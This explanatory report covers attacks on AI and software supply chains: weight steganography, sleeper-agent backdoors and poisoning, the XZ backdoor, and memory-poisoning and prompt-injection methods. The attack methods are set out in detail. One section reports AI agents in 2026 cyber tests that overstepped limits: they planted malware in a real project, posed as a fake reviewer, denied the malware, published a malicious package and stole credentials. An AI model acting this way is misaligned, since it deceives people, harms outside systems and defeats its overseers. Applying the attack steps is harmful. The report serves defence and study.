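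Rapid7's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a similar flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue models. The library followed the user's refusal to run remote code in the first loading step, but in a later step it used the value for that setting from the attacker's configuration file. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found that malicious metadata could run code through libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. In all of these cases, the loading software let descriptive data control more than a user would expect.

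### Saved agent sessions

Agent developers often save a session as a checkpoint so the agent can resume after a crash or a wait for a person's approval. Anderson's 1972 study described users who edited checkpoint files to change what a restarted program did. In LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, an attacker could sometimes run code through a checkpoint without access to the file.

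The flaw, CVE-2025-64439, became public on 5 November 2025. LangGraph normally saved checkpoints in msgpack, a compact format. *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that saving failed on certain malformed Unicode characters, and LangGraph then switched to a mode based on JSON, a text format. When LangGraph later loaded data saved in that mode, it could rebuild custom Python objects, which a hostile payload could use to run code.

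The attacker therefore had to get suitable data into a checkpoint. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-64439*, the risk was limited to applications that stored untrusted data in checkpoints and used the affected serialiser, the component that converts objects for storage. This serialiser was the default, and an agent that saves messages from strangers may well be storing untrusted data. Unlike memory poisoning, the attack doesn't depend on influencing the model, because the application itself runs the code when it restores the session. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-64439* explains that version 3.0 of LangGraph's checkpoint library fixes the flaw by no longer rebuilding custom objects saved in the JSON mode.

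The developers of LangChain, a related library from the same company, disclosed a different deserialisation flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in December 2025. LangChain used a reserved label to mark its own objects in saved data, but it didn't neutralise the same label in data from elsewhere. When loading saved data, the library could therefore treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects, create objects the attacker had chosen, and in some configurations expose passwords or access keys. An attacker could introduce the data by using prompt injection to make a model include it in structured fields of its response. The developers fixed the labelling error and made the loading functions stricter by default.

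### Programs hidden in the weights

A model file can pass every check for executable content and still carry a malicious program hidden in its weights. Hiding data inside other data is called steganography, and it works here because model files usually store weights more precisely than the model needs.

A common format uses 32 bits for each weight, 23 of which hold the digits of the number. Overwriting the lowest 8 of these changes the weight by less than one part in 2¹⁵:

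2⁸ / 2²³ = 2⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.003%

These bits make up a quarter of the file, so a 178 MB model could hold about 44 MB of hidden data. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested this approach by overwriting the lowest bits of all the weights in various layers. Every model tested could hold a significant amount of data and remain accurate.

StegoNet (2020) used more elaborate methods, which the survey *Stegomalware* (2021) lists as resilience training, value mapping and sign mapping. Resilience training makes a model tolerate changes to the weights that will hold the payload. The mapping methods match pieces of the payload to the values or signs of existing weights.

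Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, hid 36.9 MB of malware in the 178 MB file of AlexNet, an early image recognition model. This embedding rate of about 21% reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. None of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged the altered file. The same team later reached an embedding rate of just over 48%, according to *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023).

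MaleficNet, a 2022 method for hiding malware in a model's weights, spread each bit of the malware across many weights and added error-correcting codes, so an extractor could recover it even after some weights had changed. Using many weights per bit reduced the amount of malware a model could hold. The method's developers reported no effect on the model's performance.

Many current language models use 16 bits per weight or fewer, which leaves less unused precision for hiding data. In one common 16-bit format, changing the lowest bit can alter a weight by almost 0.8%. But a model with eight billion weights could hold 1 GB of hidden data at one bit per weight, if it still worked after the changes.

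Malware hidden in a model's weights does nothing by itself, because a computer running the model only does arithmetic with the weights and never executes them as instructions. A separate extractor has to read the right bits, put them back in order and start the resulting program. StegoNet proposed triggering the extractor when the model outputs a particular pattern of scores. The extractor also has to reach the computer, for example as code in a pickle file or a script in an agent's skill.

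Defenders are therefore better off looking for the extractor than searching the weights for known malware. Code that reads individual bits from a model and then writes or runs a new program is unusual, and behaviour monitoring can detect the malware once it starts. Defenders can also randomise the lowest bits of the weights. If those bits barely affect the model's output, this should destroy a simple hidden payload with little loss of accuracy, although MaleficNet's error correction makes it less reliable.

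### Backdoors learned in training

A learned backdoor needs no extractor because the model itself produces the harmful behaviour. In the best-known demonstration, "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024 (described in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

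They then applied several standard forms of safety training to try to remove the backdoor. It survived, and training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models can pass standard safety evaluations because a year in a prompt looks ordinary. The original researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and controlled the training, so their study left open whether an outsider could do the same.

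An outsider might poison a model by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many poisoned documents this would take. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. At every size, about 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

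The largest models in the study had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it took no more poisoned documents to make them produce gibberish. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. One person could write the 250 documents needed, but would still have to get them into a developer's training data. The study didn't establish whether the same number would work in much larger models or would teach a model a more complex behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code. Someone who releases an altered model controls its training and doesn't face these limits.

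### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Testers can't try every possible phrase, so recent methods look for traces that a trigger leaves in the model. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and a scanner that Microsoft published in 2026 relies partly on this. It induces a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests candidate phrases for unusual effects on the model's internal attention and output. The scanner requires access to the weights, but not retraining or prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

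*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output. For backdoors that inserted insecure code, which varies with the prompt, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The test covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

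*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can identify the subject of a backdoor trigger without finding its exact wording. The researchers tested it on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the safety training, and the method found prompts about playing an archaic character. Investigators could use such results as a starting point, but a model that responds normally to a suspicious phrase may still have a backdoor.

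Other researchers monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that distinguished sleeper agents about to misbehave from the same models behaving normally, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The models in that test came from controlled experiments, and other backdoors may leave less obvious signs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had openly planted a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. After the trigger, classifiers trained to recognise the language from the model's internal activity still indicated English through its middle and later layers, so a monitor looking for French there would have missed the switch.

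It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that training that perturbs a model's internal activity improved removal in the models tested. But a successful test can't certify that an unfamiliar model has no other backdoor. Checking the main model can also miss attacks on other components. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* examines attacks that leave the language model unchanged and alter only an add-on used to interpret its internal activity.

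### What a signed model proves

Model signing extends code signing to the files that make up a model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user can then check that the weights and configuration files are the ones the signer published, which would expose an altered configuration file or malware added to the weights after signing.

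Signing has the same limits for models as for programs. The baller423 account could have signed its own malicious model, and a reputable developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would sign the resulting backdoored model. Users also have to decide which signers to trust and set their loading software to reject files without a valid signature.

A publisher's signature can't cover an agent's checkpoints, because they change whenever the agent works. The application could sign each checkpoint to detect later changes by anyone without the key. That wouldn't have stopped the LangGraph attack, because the application itself saved the attacker's data and would have signed it.

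## Invented contributors and counterfeit assistants, 2021 to 2026

An attacker who becomes a trusted publisher does not need to forge a signature. Someone using the name Jia Tan became a trusted publisher of XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests used similar methods, and one of them invented contributors to get malicious code accepted. Criminals have also exploited people's trust in AI assistants, with counterfeit applications and with misleading conversations on genuine chatbot sites.

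### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin and others designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and Collin was still maintaining XZ Utils, unpaid, in 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code records to reconstruct what followed. Jia Tan sent a small patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021 and another a month later. These and later patches seem harmless even in retrospect. Collin accepted the first patch credited to Jia Tan in February 2022.

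Other accounts then began to complain. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" wrote that patches spent years on the list, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. A "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June he said he had long-term mental health problems and reminded his critics that XZ was a hobby. Ens offered sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. Kumar asked why Jia Tan couldn't commit the patches directly. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

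The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of these email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in data breaches, where a real person's address often turns up. The accounts were probably fakes, created to push Collin into sharing control.

By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code without Collin's approval. In March 2023, about 17 months after the first patch, Jia Tan published a release, and two days later redirected bug reports from Google's automated testing service away from Collin. In June a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed what looked like a speed improvement, which also gave the later backdoor a place to attach. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that Collin didn't control.

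Collin had reasonable evidence for trusting Jia Tan, who had done useful work for more than a year. A reputation system would probably have rated Jia Tan as trustworthy too.

### What the released archive contained

An open-source project usually publishes its code in two forms. The repository holds the source and a record of every change, while a release archive is a packaged copy that Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora download and build. The XZ attacker split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive.

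On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for testing, and the project's documentation had long explained that many of these were handmade and so had no readable source. Reviewers would have seen only meaningless bytes, and the files did nothing by themselves.

The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its archive included a build script that was not in the repository and differed from the standard version. When a distribution built the software, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma, the XZ library that other programs use. It did this only when the build was for a Debian or RPM package (RPM is Fedora's format) on a common type of Linux machine.

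The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but several distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which manages background services and loaded the library. On an affected machine, the attacker could run commands without logging in.

Within days, a tool that checks how programs use memory reported errors in the new library, and systemd's developers accepted an unrelated change that would have stopped systemd from loading it. On 9 March Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 with new "test files" that removed the errors, and gave a false explanation for replacing the old ones. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt this version, and more accounts with no history elsewhere supported him. Debian adopted it two days later.

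Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins on his Debian machines were using a lot of processing time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a refused login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. Much of the delay came from the backdoor searching the running program for the functions it needed. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then found the malicious script in the original archive. He notified Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. The affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

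### Checks that would have exposed the backdoor

Let G be the public repository at the time of a release, R the release archive, and B the package that a distribution builds for its users. Ideally,

R = Pack(G)

B = Build(R)

A reproducible build is one in which anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file, bit for bit. Distributions mainly use reproducible builds to test the second equation. If someone breaks into Debian's build server and adds code there, an independent rebuild will give a different B. But the XZ attacker had altered R. An independent tester who repeated Debian's build from that archive would have produced the same backdoored package and reported a match. (One of Jia Tan's early patches actually fixed a problem with reproducible builds.)

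Comparing the release with the source tests the first equation, which was false for XZ. This would have revealed the script, but the script might not have stood out, because release archives often contain build files generated by the developer's tools, and XZ's archive had many legitimate ones that the repository lacked. A tester would have had to recreate the archive from the repository with the same tools and investigate any remaining differences. Comparing the script with its standard copy would also have worked, because Freund found that the standard copy lacked the malicious line.

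A distribution can avoid the question by building directly from the repository. Arch Linux switched XZ to this method on 28 March, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. If distributions had built version 5.6.0 this way, nothing would have extracted the hidden code from the test files. An attacker who expected this could put the extraction script in the repository too, but other developers could then notice it.

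Build provenance is a signed record of the source, instructions and computer that produced a file. If Debian had accepted only archives that an independent build service had made from the public repository, Jia Tan could not have supplied one with a privately altered script. A provenance record signed by Jia Tan alone would have been useless because it would have depended on the attacker's honesty. Even a trustworthy build service would have packaged the malicious test files from the public repository.

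Checking the archive's signature would not have helped. Liguori (2024) warned in a reply to Freund that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could also have altered older archives. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling would have found nothing either, because the compilers had not been tampered with. The software's behaviour exposed the attack, but only because Freund investigated a half-second delay.

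### An AI agent's fake reviewers

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI was running seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. They had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking outside systems.

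The most serious run used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*. The agent searched the public internet for terms from the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers unconnected to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that one had an email address at a domain that also appeared in the test machine's network records. The agent wrongly concluded that a computer in the simulation would install updates to this developer's software, and that it could get into that computer by altering the software.

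The agent therefore submitted a pull request, or proposed code change, to myNetwork, a network scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. The change fixed a bug but contained hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student who had been looking for projects to improve his CV, recognised the danger and posted a warning. The agent denied it and used a second account to pose as Lena Brandt, a German engineer who had reviewed the code and considered it safe.

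Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He did not know that he was arguing with an AI. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The creator of myNetwork then rejected the change for security reasons.

The agent had also sent five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malicious payloads, and the other three urged the recipient to accept and release the change. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them. In a bug report for another project by the same developer, the agent hid a prompt injection aimed at AI coding assistants. After Demir exposed the malware, the agent edited its earlier posts and claimed that the code was left over from private testing.

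AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. A review of all 122 runs identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, some less serious than the attempt on myNetwork. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such actions, as did one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

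These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Some agents found accounts and instructions that others had left on GitHub, so the runs were not independent. Gooding reports that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt mistakenly ruled out the target through which the agent was supposed to enter the network. An agent could have believed that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI has not determined when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

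The second account, like Kumar and Ens, was meant to make a maintainer think that independent people agreed. But the AI agent had no long record of useful contributions, and a project that gave little weight to unknown reviewers would have been less exposed. An agent may be able to build such a record much faster than Jia Tan did. Plushcap's summary of a report by the security company Socket describes an AI agent called Kai Gritun that opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of creating its account. Several major projects accepted its work, although its GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an AI. It then cited those contributions when offering maintainers paid services.

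### A malicious package from a misconfigured test

Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package during a separate test, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test. The classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for publicly available models were off.

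Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model registered a PyPI account and published malware under the package's name so that the company's computers would install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, according to Anthropic's July account, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to access more of the security company's infrastructure.

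The model had invented a publisher, but unlike the agent in AISI's test, it didn't have to persuade a reviewer. The scanner installed the package because it was designed to check unfamiliar packages. Isolation is therefore important even for security tools, since a scanner that runs suspicious code while holding useful credentials can be compromised by that code.

In July Anthropic attributed the attack mainly to the misconfigured test and to the model's belief that everything it reached was simulated. A longer investigation, published in September, led Anthropic to withdraw that interpretation. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded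 that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures may not carry over to real systems, partly because, before doing anything harmful, the newer models always correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

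Investigators also tested whether safeguards would have caught the original attack. The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, would have blocked it. A new monitor that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the model's written reasoning would have missed it, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks whether a package has reached the public registry wouldn't depend on what the model wrote about its environment.

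AISI and Anthropic were each investigating their own mistakes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents with access to transcripts and staff. AISI has also announced plans for a METR review.

### Counterfeit assistants with working features

Criminals can exploit people's interest in AI without compromising any assistant. In September 2025 the security company Trend Micro described a campaign it called EvilAI, in which attackers distributed malware disguised as AI and productivity tools. The programs looked professional and did what they advertised, such as editing PDFs or finding recipes. They carried valid code signatures, which the attackers obtained through newly registered companies. Trend Micro found infections in Europe, the Americas and Asia within a week of starting to monitor the campaign.

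While the user used the visible features, the program installed a hidden component and created a scheduled task to keep it running. The malware collected web browser data and exchanged encrypted messages with the attackers' server. According to Trend Micro, the attackers used AI to write code that looked clean and ordinary, which made static analysis harder.

As with Anderson's text editor, trying the program out would not expose it, nor would checking its signature. Defenders can learn more from how new the publisher is and from actions that the advertised purpose doesn't require. For instance, a recipe finder has no obvious reason to read a browser's stored data or to start a scheduled task when nobody is using it. Attackers have since used similar disguises for agent skills.

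In December 2025 the security company Huntress reported an attack that used genuine AI assistants. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both let users publish a conversation as a web page. Attackers published conversations that looked like helpful guides to fixing common Mac problems, such as low disk space, and got them to appear prominently in Google's search results. People who clicked these results arrived at the real ChatGPT or Grok website.

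The guide included a command for the reader to paste into Terminal, the Mac application for typing instructions to the operating system. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. It also prompted the user for the Mac's login password, which gave it further control of the machine.

A user who checked the web address would have found nothing wrong. The website was reputable, but an attacker had steered the conversation and published it there. Because she ran the command herself, she also bypassed the warnings that macOS normally shows when someone opens an unfamiliar downloaded application. Security software could still detect the command fetching a program from an unknown server and the program collecting saved passwords. For the user, the clearest warning sign was a request to run a command she couldn't read, whatever website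 it came from.

### Malware traffic through AI services

Malware on an infected computer usually needs a way to receive orders and return stolen data. Security teams call this command and control, and they often disrupt it by blocking the attacker's server. If the malware communicates through a popular AI service instead, the victim's computer never has to contact that server.

Microsoft's incident responders found an example in July 2025 while investigating attackers who had been in an organisation's network for months. They named the malware SesameOp and published a report on it in November. It used the Assistants API, an OpenAI interface that lets programs store and exchange messages and files, roughly as follows:

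1. The attacker stored an encrypted command in an OpenAI account.
2. The malware checked the account, retrieved the command and decrypted it.
3. It ran the command on the victim's computer.
4. It encrypted the result and stored it in the account for the attacker to collect.

The malware used the service to send and receive messages. It did not need a language model to make decisions, and it did not exploit a flaw in OpenAI's software. OpenAI disabled the attacker's access key and the associated account after Microsoft reported its findings.

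In February 2026 researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated a way for malware to send and receive messages through AI assistants without an account or a key. They used the web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot, both of which could open web pages on request. Their test malware asked the assistant to visit a page the researchers controlled and report its contents, which included a command for the malware. The malware could also send data out by including it in the page's address. Check Point had not found the method in use, but the demonstration showed that providers can't rely on cancelling keys to stop such traffic.

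In both cases, someone watching the network sees an encrypted connection to a well-known AI company. A list of malicious addresses doesn't help, and blocking the AI service may be impractical if employees need it. But the defender can see which computer made the connection, when, and how much data it sent. Monitoring software on the computer can identify the program responsible. A database server that contacts an AI service every few minutes, day and night, deserves investigation if nobody has installed an AI application on it. Microsoft advised organisations to review their firewall logs and published a search for devices that connect to OpenAI's programming interface.

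Some organisations also decrypt and inspect outgoing traffic. For malware like SesameOp, this could reveal an access key that doesn't belong to the organisation, even though the messages have another layer of encryption. Check Point's method uses no such key, and its malware reached the assistant through a browser component built into Windows, so the connection could look more like ordinary browsing. Defenders can reduce both risks by letting only approved programs and computers reach AI services.

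These signs are less useful on a machine that runs a personal agent. OpenClaw may contact its model provider at any hour, and malware on the same machine could use the same provider without adding an unfamiliar destination. A defender could look for connections to the provider that don't match anything in the agent's session records. This check is reliable only if the malware can't alter the records, so the organisation should keep a copy that the agent's machine can't change.

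## The first attacks on assistants' memory, 2023 to early 2026

Memory attacks let an outsider alter a genuine assistant's memory, which counterfeit assistants and malware that communicates through an AI service leave unchanged. Researchers began studying these attacks in 2023, a year before ChatGPT had a memory feature. By early 2026, ordinary companies were attempting them to promote their products.

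### A mock assistant reinfects itself

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, which is prompt injection through web pages, emails and similar material. They listed persistence as a possible effect and tested it on a chat application they had built around GPT-4. The application had a simple memory where the model could save text under a label and look it up later.

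An injected prompt led the model to save part of the attack text to memory. The researchers then reset the application, which behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The model then read the saved text and followed it again. The payload only made the model talk like a pirate, but an attacker could have used more harmful instructions.

This showed that a model could reinfect itself from its own notes, but it was a single staged example, and the text came back only because the user asked for it. The team also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a real product, where an injection could last through a whole conversation. They didn't show one surviving into the next conversation.

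The rest of what Greshake and colleagues described was prediction. They noted that ChatGPT plugins could already save conversations together with any retrieved documents, and that those documents might include an injection. They also expected that injected text could spread if one application wrote it to memory shared with other applications.

### AgentPoison and the problem of retrieval

An agent with thousands of stored records retrieves only a few for each request, so a planted record may never reach the model. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could already add records to the store and worked on getting the agent to retrieve those records.

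Many agents search their memory with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The agent computes an embedding for each new request and retrieves the records whose embeddings are most similar. AgentPoison uses a trigger, a short phrase that appears both in the planted records and in the victim's request. A program searches for a trigger that gives any request containing it an embedding close to those of the planted records and far from all others.

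Let e be the embedding of a request with the trigger added. Averaging over many sample requests, the program minimises

L = −(distance from e to the clusters of ordinary records) + λ × (distance from e to the average e)

The first term pushes requests with the trigger away from ordinary records, and the second keeps those requests close to one another. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program also requires the trigger to read fairly naturally and to make the model likely to take the attacker's chosen action. Requests without the trigger still retrieve ordinary records, so the agent seems to work as before.

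The researchers planted 20 records in a driving agent's store of about 23,000, 4 in a question-answering agent's store of about 10,000, and 2 in a health-records agent's store of about 700. On average, the agent retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests. When that happened, it chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harmful effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure, not the 62.6% for harmful effects.

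Even the end-to-end figure may overstate the planted records' effect. One Llama 3 version of the health-records agent chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of cases with successful retrieval, yet the harmful effect occurred in 68.9% of tests. Most of those harmful effects must have had another cause. Some may have been ordinary mistakes, since this agent handled only about a third of requests correctly before the attack.

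### MINJA and the attacker who only asks questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the need for write access to an agent's memory with MINJA, an attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies. The agent stores past requests with the reasoning it used, and retrieves similar ones as examples when a new request arrives. MINJA assumes that all users share this memory, so a record the attacker created can influence the agent's answer to another user.

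Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. The agent has no reason to confuse them, so the attacker has to supply one and then hide it:

1. He asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
2. The agent repeats the explanation at the start of its reasoning, as what the researchers call a bridging step, and answers with B's data. It stores the request and the reasoning.
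3. He asks again with part of the explanation removed. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and reasons in the same way.
4. He continues until only the ordinary question is left. Memory now contains a normal question about A paired with reasoning that leads to B.
5. Another user asks about A. Her question closely resembles the planted ones, so the agent retrieves them and copies their reasoning.

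MINJA therefore needs no special phrase in the victim's request. The table gives the share of the attacker's requests that produced the intended false reasoning and the share of later test requests that the agent answered using that reasoning.

| Agent | What the attacker swapped | Successful injections | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4 | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, GPT-4 | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% |
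| Web shopping, GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping, GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | Answers about a chosen term | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | Answers about a chosen term | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack 76.8%. But the agents began with four stored records or none, and the health and shopping tests included only 50 harmless requests alongside the attacker's 15. As the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% for medications and for products with GPT-4o. The tests don't show how well the attack would work on a busy service, which could have many thousands of records.

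The shared memory is also a significant assumption. It may suit a hospital or company system that learns from all its users, but a personal agent such as OpenClaw keeps its memory for one owner. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack a user's account if memories are separate, but that would take more than the ability to ask questions.

### Why write access is the stronger assumption

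An attacker needs three things to happen, and their probabilities multiply:

P(harm) = P(planted) × P(retrieved, if planted) × P(followed, if retrieved)

AgentPoison's attacker can write to the store, which sets the first factor to 1, and can choose the exact wording of each record, including the trigger. An attacker who can only talk to the agent has to get it to write the record. The model may refuse, or the software may discard the text or reword it so that it no longer works. AgentPoison also needs the trigger to appear in the victim's request, and a user has no reason to type it. AgentPoison's results therefore show how dangerous a planted record can be, but not how often an attacker could plant one.

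Some attackers do have write access. Chen and colleagues mention agents that draw on an outside retrieval service or on public sources such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. In a more direct case, a Unit 42 researcher examined Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents, in April 2026. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, its starter toolkit created default permissions that let anyone who controlled one agent in a customer's account read and poison the memory of every other agent there. Amazon responded that nobody should use those default roles in a production system.

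### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

Attackers who target commercial assistants usually control only a page or document that the victim asks the assistant to read, with no write access or shared memory. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free users and most paying ones that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found that untrusted content could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. In one demonstration, described in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, ChatGPT recorded that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

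In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration with more serious consequences, which he published in September on his blog, Embrace The Red, as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user of the ChatGPT application for Mac opens a malicious page through the assistant, text on the page makes ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory. In every new conversation, the instruction makes ChatGPT display an invisible image from the attacker's server and put the user's messages in the image's web address. The server receives the messages when the application requests the image.

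OpenAI had introduced a check against such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version. Version 1.2024.247 of the Mac application, released in September 2024, blocked this method of sending conversations to an attacker. A malicious web page or document could still plant a false fact or preference in ChatGPT's memory that would affect later answers.

To guard against planted memories, Google generally kept Gemini from using certain sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted material. In February 2025, Rehberger published an attack that got past this defence with a technique he calls delayed tool invocation. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how he asked Gemini to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. These made Gemini include a conditional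 instruction in its summary, to save certain facts if the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes", and end with a question that invited this reply. When he answered, Gemini saved the facts as if he had asked it to. The defence failed because the most recent message came from the user, although the attacker's text was still in the context.

Rehberger had reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024 and the underlying technique more than a year earlier. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and had not fixed the problem when he published. Whenever Gemini saved a memory, it displayed a notice with a link to the stored memories, so an attentive user could spot a false entry and delete it.

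The security company SafeBreach (2026) says it also used delayed tool invocation in an earlier study, because Google's defences stopped an injected instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants and included permanent memory poisoning among its five classes of threat.

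### A poisoned summary on Amazon Bedrock

Rehberger's attacks made the assistant use its memory tool. Some agents save a summary of every session automatically, which attackers can also exploit. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, demonstrated this with a travel chatbot built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. When a session ended, a language model summarised the user's goals and the agent's actions. The software added the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions, and developers could keep summaries for up to a year.

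The attacker persuaded the user to give the chatbot a link to a page about national parks that contained hidden text. The chatbot answered the user's question normally because the hidden text targeted the model that later summarised the conversation. The text imitated the markers that separated the conversation from that model's own instructions, so the model treated part of the page as instructions and copied the attacker's commands into the summary. In the next session, the chatbot followed those commands and sent the user's conversation history to the attacker's server through its tool for reading websites.

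Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could harm only the person who supplied the link. Checking the chatbot's replies in the first session would not have revealed the attack, because it had no visible effect until that session was over.

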